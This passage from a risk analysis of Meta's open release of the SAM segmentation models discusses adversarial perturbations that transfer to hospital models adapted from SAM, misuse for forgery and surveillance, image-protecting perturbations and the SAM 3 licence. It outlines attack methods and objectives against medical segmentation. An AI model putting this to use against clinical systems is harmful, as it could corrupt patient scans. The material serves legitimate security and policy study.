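The attack nearly destroyed the performance of the model with the same encoder design, even though its decoder was different. The two models that shared neither the encoder nor the decoder design lost 31% and 44% of their scores. Those losses would be serious in a hospital, but the test favoured the attacker, who knew the task and had the correct masks. Someone attacking a private SAM adaptation usually wouldn't know the task or have the masks.

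*Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) tested whether adversarial perturbations made for SAM also worked on SEEM, another promptable model. They had limited success, which the paper attributes to the models' very different encoders.

Taken together, these results suggest that withholding SAM's weights would have made attacks on adapted models noticeably harder. How much harder is unknown, because no published study appears to have attacked a SAM-based adapted model with an unrelated open encoder as the surrogate. The quantity to measure is:

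added damage = (damage using public SAM) − (damage using the best surrogate available without it)

The attack by Xia and colleagues cut the CT model's Dice score from 81.9 to 5.2, a loss of 76.7 points. If the same attack using the best unrelated encoder left Dice at 60, public SAM would account for about 55 of those points, but if it left Dice at 15, public SAM would account for about 10. Testing this would mean repeating the attack with encoders such as DINOv2, MAE and CLIP, at the same budget and with the same kind of feature loss. The comparison should also include random noise.

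SAM 3 needs a separate test because its image encoder comes from the Perception Encoder, which Meta also published. If Meta had withheld only SAM 3, an attacker could have used the Perception Encoder as a related surrogate. Wang and colleagues assumed full access to SAM 3 when they designed their universal perturbation, so their results don't show how well an attack using that surrogate would work.

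### What developers would have used instead

If Meta hadn't released SAM's weights, the hospital probably couldn't have built the same model, although the comparison so far assumes it would have had one. It might have fine-tuned SAM through Meta's API, if Meta allowed that, but it would have had to send its scans to Meta. More likely, it would have chosen another open encoder.

That would have moved the weakness to a different model. Anyone can download DINOv2, for example, and the attack on it described earlier left a segmentation system almost useless. SAM's release may have added almost no risk if the hospital would otherwise have used DINOv2, but it probably added a lot if the alternative was a small network trained on the hospital's own scans. That network might have been less accurate on ordinary scans, though.

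Existing defences such as signed scans and restricted archives work the same way whichever surrogate model the attacker used, so a hospital would need them even if SAM were private. At best, new defences inside the model have recovered only part of the accuracy lost to attacks.

Releasing SAM only through an API would not have made the model more robust, and outsiders would have found its weaknesses harder to measure. Kapoor and Bommasani warn against assuming that closed models are safer without examining their safeguards. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* reports a small outside test of an online SAM service. The researchers computed perturbations on the public ViT-B model and uploaded a few hand-picked images to the service. Some of the attacks worked, though not for every click in the targeted area. The test used too few images to give a success rate.

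### Many systems on one encoder

Kapoor and Bommasani also discuss monoculture, the danger that many systems fail together because they depend on the same component. They cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on processors that created security risks across the industry because so many computers used chips from Intel or based on ARM's designs. They argue that open models can reduce this danger because developers can customise them more freely, which makes their behaviour more varied.

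Models adapted from SAM produce very different outputs, but most of them keep its encoder. Qin and colleagues degraded the performance of several kinds of adapted model with perturbations that targeted only the encoder.

Using different decoders with the same encoder can protect against an attack designed for one task, but not against one aimed at the encoder's features. Pulfer and colleagues trained a classifier and a segmentation system on top of the same DINOv2 encoder. Attacking the classifier barely changed the outlines in the segmentation, and attacking the segmentation system left the classifier's answer unchanged for three of six example images. When they attacked the encoder's features instead, both systems failed.

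Developers might try to hide which encoder they used, but *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes a way to identify the public encoder behind a service. One of its experiments looks for the encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, among seven candidates from the CLIP family.

A popular closed SAM would also have created a monoculture, as Intel's chips did even though their designs were private. Openness changes who can study the shared model. Long and colleagues, for example, used the public weights to build both an attack and a partial defence.

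So far attackers have gained more from this than defenders. A developer can test whether a model is fragile but has no reliable way to repair it. A hospital that hasn't yet deployed its model can still use the result to choose another encoder or keep a clinician in charge of every outline. But such tests don't seem to be routine, and hospitals that don't run them benefit much less.

Publishing SAM very probably made it easier to attack the models built from it. The increase in actual harm is unknown and may be small, since there are no recorded attacks and getting an altered image into a closed system is still difficult. An assessor in April 2023 could hardly have reached this conclusion, because UMI-GRAT didn't exist yet and, as Kapoor and Bommasani acknowledge, their method can't account for risks nobody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also says that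 a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm could follow, and it recommends setting triggers for a new evaluation. For SAM, a sensible trigger would be a new attack that transfers to adapted models.

### Misuse of segmentation itself

The second threat is someone who uses SAM as Meta intended, to outline objects, but for a harmful purpose. Forgers could cut a person out of one photograph and paste them into another. Police or soldiers could follow people and vehicles through video.

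Documented cases of misuse are hard to find. Lu and colleagues warn that people could use SAM to steal artwork or make misleading news images, but they don't describe an incident. The security studies discussed so far don't report anyone using SAM for surveillance or military targeting either. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such uses haven't happened, because armies and police forces rarely publish these details, and a model running on someone's own computer leaves no record with Meta.

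Without SAM, a forger could trace an object's outline by hand or use the selection tools in an image editor. SAM saves time, but an image generator does the harder job of filling the selected area convincingly. SAM therefore probably adds little risk when someone makes a single forgery, and more when someone makes thousands.

It is less clear whether releasing SAM added to the risk of surveillance. Software for detecting and tracking people existed before SAM, and SAM can't identify individuals. But SAM 3 makes it easier to search video for something no one has trained a detector to find, such as a particular kind of bag. There is no evidence yet that anyone has used it this way to cause harm.

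An API would offer more protection against someone searching thousands of hours of video than against transfer attacks, because all the video would have to go to the provider, who could notice. But the provider might not be able to tell whether the user wanted to count traffic or choose targets, since both involve outlining vehicles. Kapoor and Bommasani describe the same difficulty with searches for software flaws, where a provider can't easily separate legitimate searches from criminal ones.

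### Perturbations that protect an image

The owner of an image can use adversarial perturbations too. Lu and colleagues proposed adding one to a picture before publishing it, so that SAM can't cut out its contents. Their method, Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), has two stages.

The first stage makes a bent version of the picture. For every pixel, the algorithm chooses a direction and a distance to move it, so that shapes change while small areas still look natural. It also checks that a small perturbation could plausibly imitate the result. The second stage leaves the original picture's shapes alone and looks for a perturbation that makes its features resemble those of the bent version:

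minimise d(bent image, x + δ) − d(x, x + δ), where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

Here d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two images' encoder features, so a small d means that the encoder treats the images as similar. Lu and colleagues used a target image because it made the attack transfer better. When they only pushed features away from those of the clean image, the features changed on the surrogate but hardly changed on another SAM. Pushing them towards the features of a natural-looking image changed them by similar amounts on both models.

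They tested UAD on 1,000 images containing 98,875 masks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They computed every perturbation on ViT-B.

| Model used on the protected image | Average IoU | Masks with IoU below 50% | Masks with IoU below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM ViT-B | 51.5 | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| SAM ViT-L | 66.1 | 26.4% | 12.3% |
| SAM ViT-H | 69.0 | 23.4% | 10.2% |
| FastSAM | 28.8 | 70.0% | 59.6% |

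UAD beat the six other attacks in the comparison, but it offers weak protection. On ViT-H, more than three quarters of the masks still overlapped the real object by at least half. FastSAM did much worse, but its score was only 38.1 even under the weakest attack. It may do poorly on these images without any attack, and the comparison includes no scores for clean images to check this.

An artist trying to protect a picture from segmentation needs every model to fail on every attempt, because a thief can try another click, another version of SAM or an ordinary image editor. Someone attacking a hospital's system may need only one bad mask from one model. The artist's protection can also stop working on newer models, and the artist can't update copies of the picture that other people have already saved. *DarkLLM* tested UAD on the large SAM 2 with box prompts, and average IoU fell only from 74.9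 to 73.0 on ADE20K and from 73.9 to 72.7 on COCO, though it fell further on Cityscapes, from 62.7 to 53.4.

*Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (Song, Luo and Wan, 2025) uses perturbations to reveal edits instead of preventing them. The owner adds a perturbation to a photograph so that SAM gives almost the same output value at every pixel, as it might for a blank sheet of paper. If someone later changes part of the photograph, that part no longer carries the right perturbation and stands out in SAM's output. Software then picks a cut-off value and marks the edited area.

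An ordinary attack left traces of edges and textures that would look like edits, so Song and colleagues concentrated the perturbation on fine detail and tried to preserve the picture's overall appearance. They computed it on ViT-H with a limit of 16/255, twice what many attack studies allow, so some owners may notice the change.

The method located changes in images edited with five AI tools, with F1 scores (the same as Dice for masks) from 0.954 to 0.973. EditGuard, an earlier method that hides information in the image, scored about 0.966. Under random image degradation, the new method reached 0.945. On six older collections of edited photographs, it scored between 0.31 and 0.81, only slightly better than EditGuard.

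The tests don't include a forger who knows about the protection. They could edit the photograph, download SAM and compute a new perturbation over the whole edited image, which might make it look blank to SAM again. A digital signature would be harder to fake because the forger would need the owner's private key, but it wouldn't show which part of the picture had changed.

Both protections rely on gradients from SAM's public weights, so they would have been harder to build if SAM had been available only through an API, though misuse would have been easier to monitor.

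### What the two licences allow

Meta released the original SAM and SAM 2 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change and sell them for any purpose, as long as they pass on the licence and the required notices. The permission is irrevocable, so Meta can't later forbid military use of these versions.

SAM 3 comes with stricter terms. Meta's *SAM License* (2025), dated 19 November, covers the weights, the code and the documentation.

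| | Apache 2.0 (SAM and SAM 2) | SAM License (SAM 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sharing copies | Allowed, with the licence and notices | Allowed, under the same licence and with a copy of it |
| Sharing an adapted model | The developer can set other terms for their own changes | The SAM License applies to the adapted model too |
| Military use, espionage and weapons | No restriction | Forbidden, at least where trade controls prohibit it |
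| Surveillance and forgery | No restriction | No specific ban, but users must obey the law, including privacy law |
| Attacks on adapted models | No restriction | No specific ban, but users must obey the law |
| If the user breaks the terms | Meta can enforce its copyright | Meta can also end the licence, and the user must then delete SAM 3 |

The military clause is less clear than summaries of it suggest. It forbids activities covered by ITAR, the US rules on trade in defence goods and services. It also forbids end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". This second ban could cover all military use, or only the military uses that trade controls already prohibit. Either reading would exclude a company making guidance software for US missiles. An army whose project broke no trade rule might argue that the clause doesn't apply to it.

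The licence also forbids users from trying to "discover the underlying components" of SAM 3, even though Meta publishes the code and weights. Computing gradients probably doesn't break this rule, because it uses the model as published. Meta also expects people to publish research on SAM, since the licence requires them to acknowledge the model when they do. But the licence doesn't explicitly permit security testing, which might worry a cautious hospital's lawyers.

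Other terms matter more to someone adapting the model. Meta provides SAM 3 without a warranty and has no duty to support it, so a developer can't demand a fix for a security flaw. If a third party brings a claim against Meta over a developer's use of SAM 3, the developer must indemnify Meta. A hospital that gives its adapted model to a clinic must include the licence. Meta can also change the terms with immediate effect, as long as the new version is similar in spirit, and anyone who keeps using SAM 3 accepts the change.

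### What the licence and the gate can stop

The licence works best on organisations that worry about being sued. A defence supplier with a legal department may well avoid SAM 3, but it can use SAM 2 instead, so it mainly loses some capability. Someone who breaks into a hospital's archive is already committing a crime and has little reason to care about a licence. Meta can end that person's permission only if it finds out what they did, and it can't check that they deleted their copy of the model. Kapoor and Bommasani likewise argue that restrictions on the use of open models in general are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore.

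The gate on the official download page is a second control. Meta collects contact information from people who ask for the model, so it could turn away anyone it recognises as a sanctions target. The gate also discourages casual downloads and gives Meta a record of who asked.

But the licence weakens the gate by letting anyone who gets through share the weights. They have to include the licence, but they don't have to check who is downloading or collect contact details. Æmotion Studio describes its copy of SAM 3 as an "ungated mirror" and supplies the licence with it, so it may be fully complying with Meta's terms. People who use the copy are still formally bound by the licence, but Meta doesn't learn who they are.

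A ban on sharing SAM 3 might not have worked either. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA language model in 2023, and Kapoor and Bommasani cite that release as proof that such limits are hard to enforce. Meta would also have had to forbid developers from publishing adapted versions of SAM 3, which would have defeated much of the purpose of releasing it.

The gate might be more useful for security warnings. If researchers found a serious flaw in SAM 3, Meta could write to everyone who had downloaded it from the official page, but not to the many people who had downloaded Comfy-Org's more popular copy or someone else's fine-tuned or compressed version. Meta could reach more of them by requiring anyone who shares SAM 3 to pass on security notices, but the current licence has no such term.
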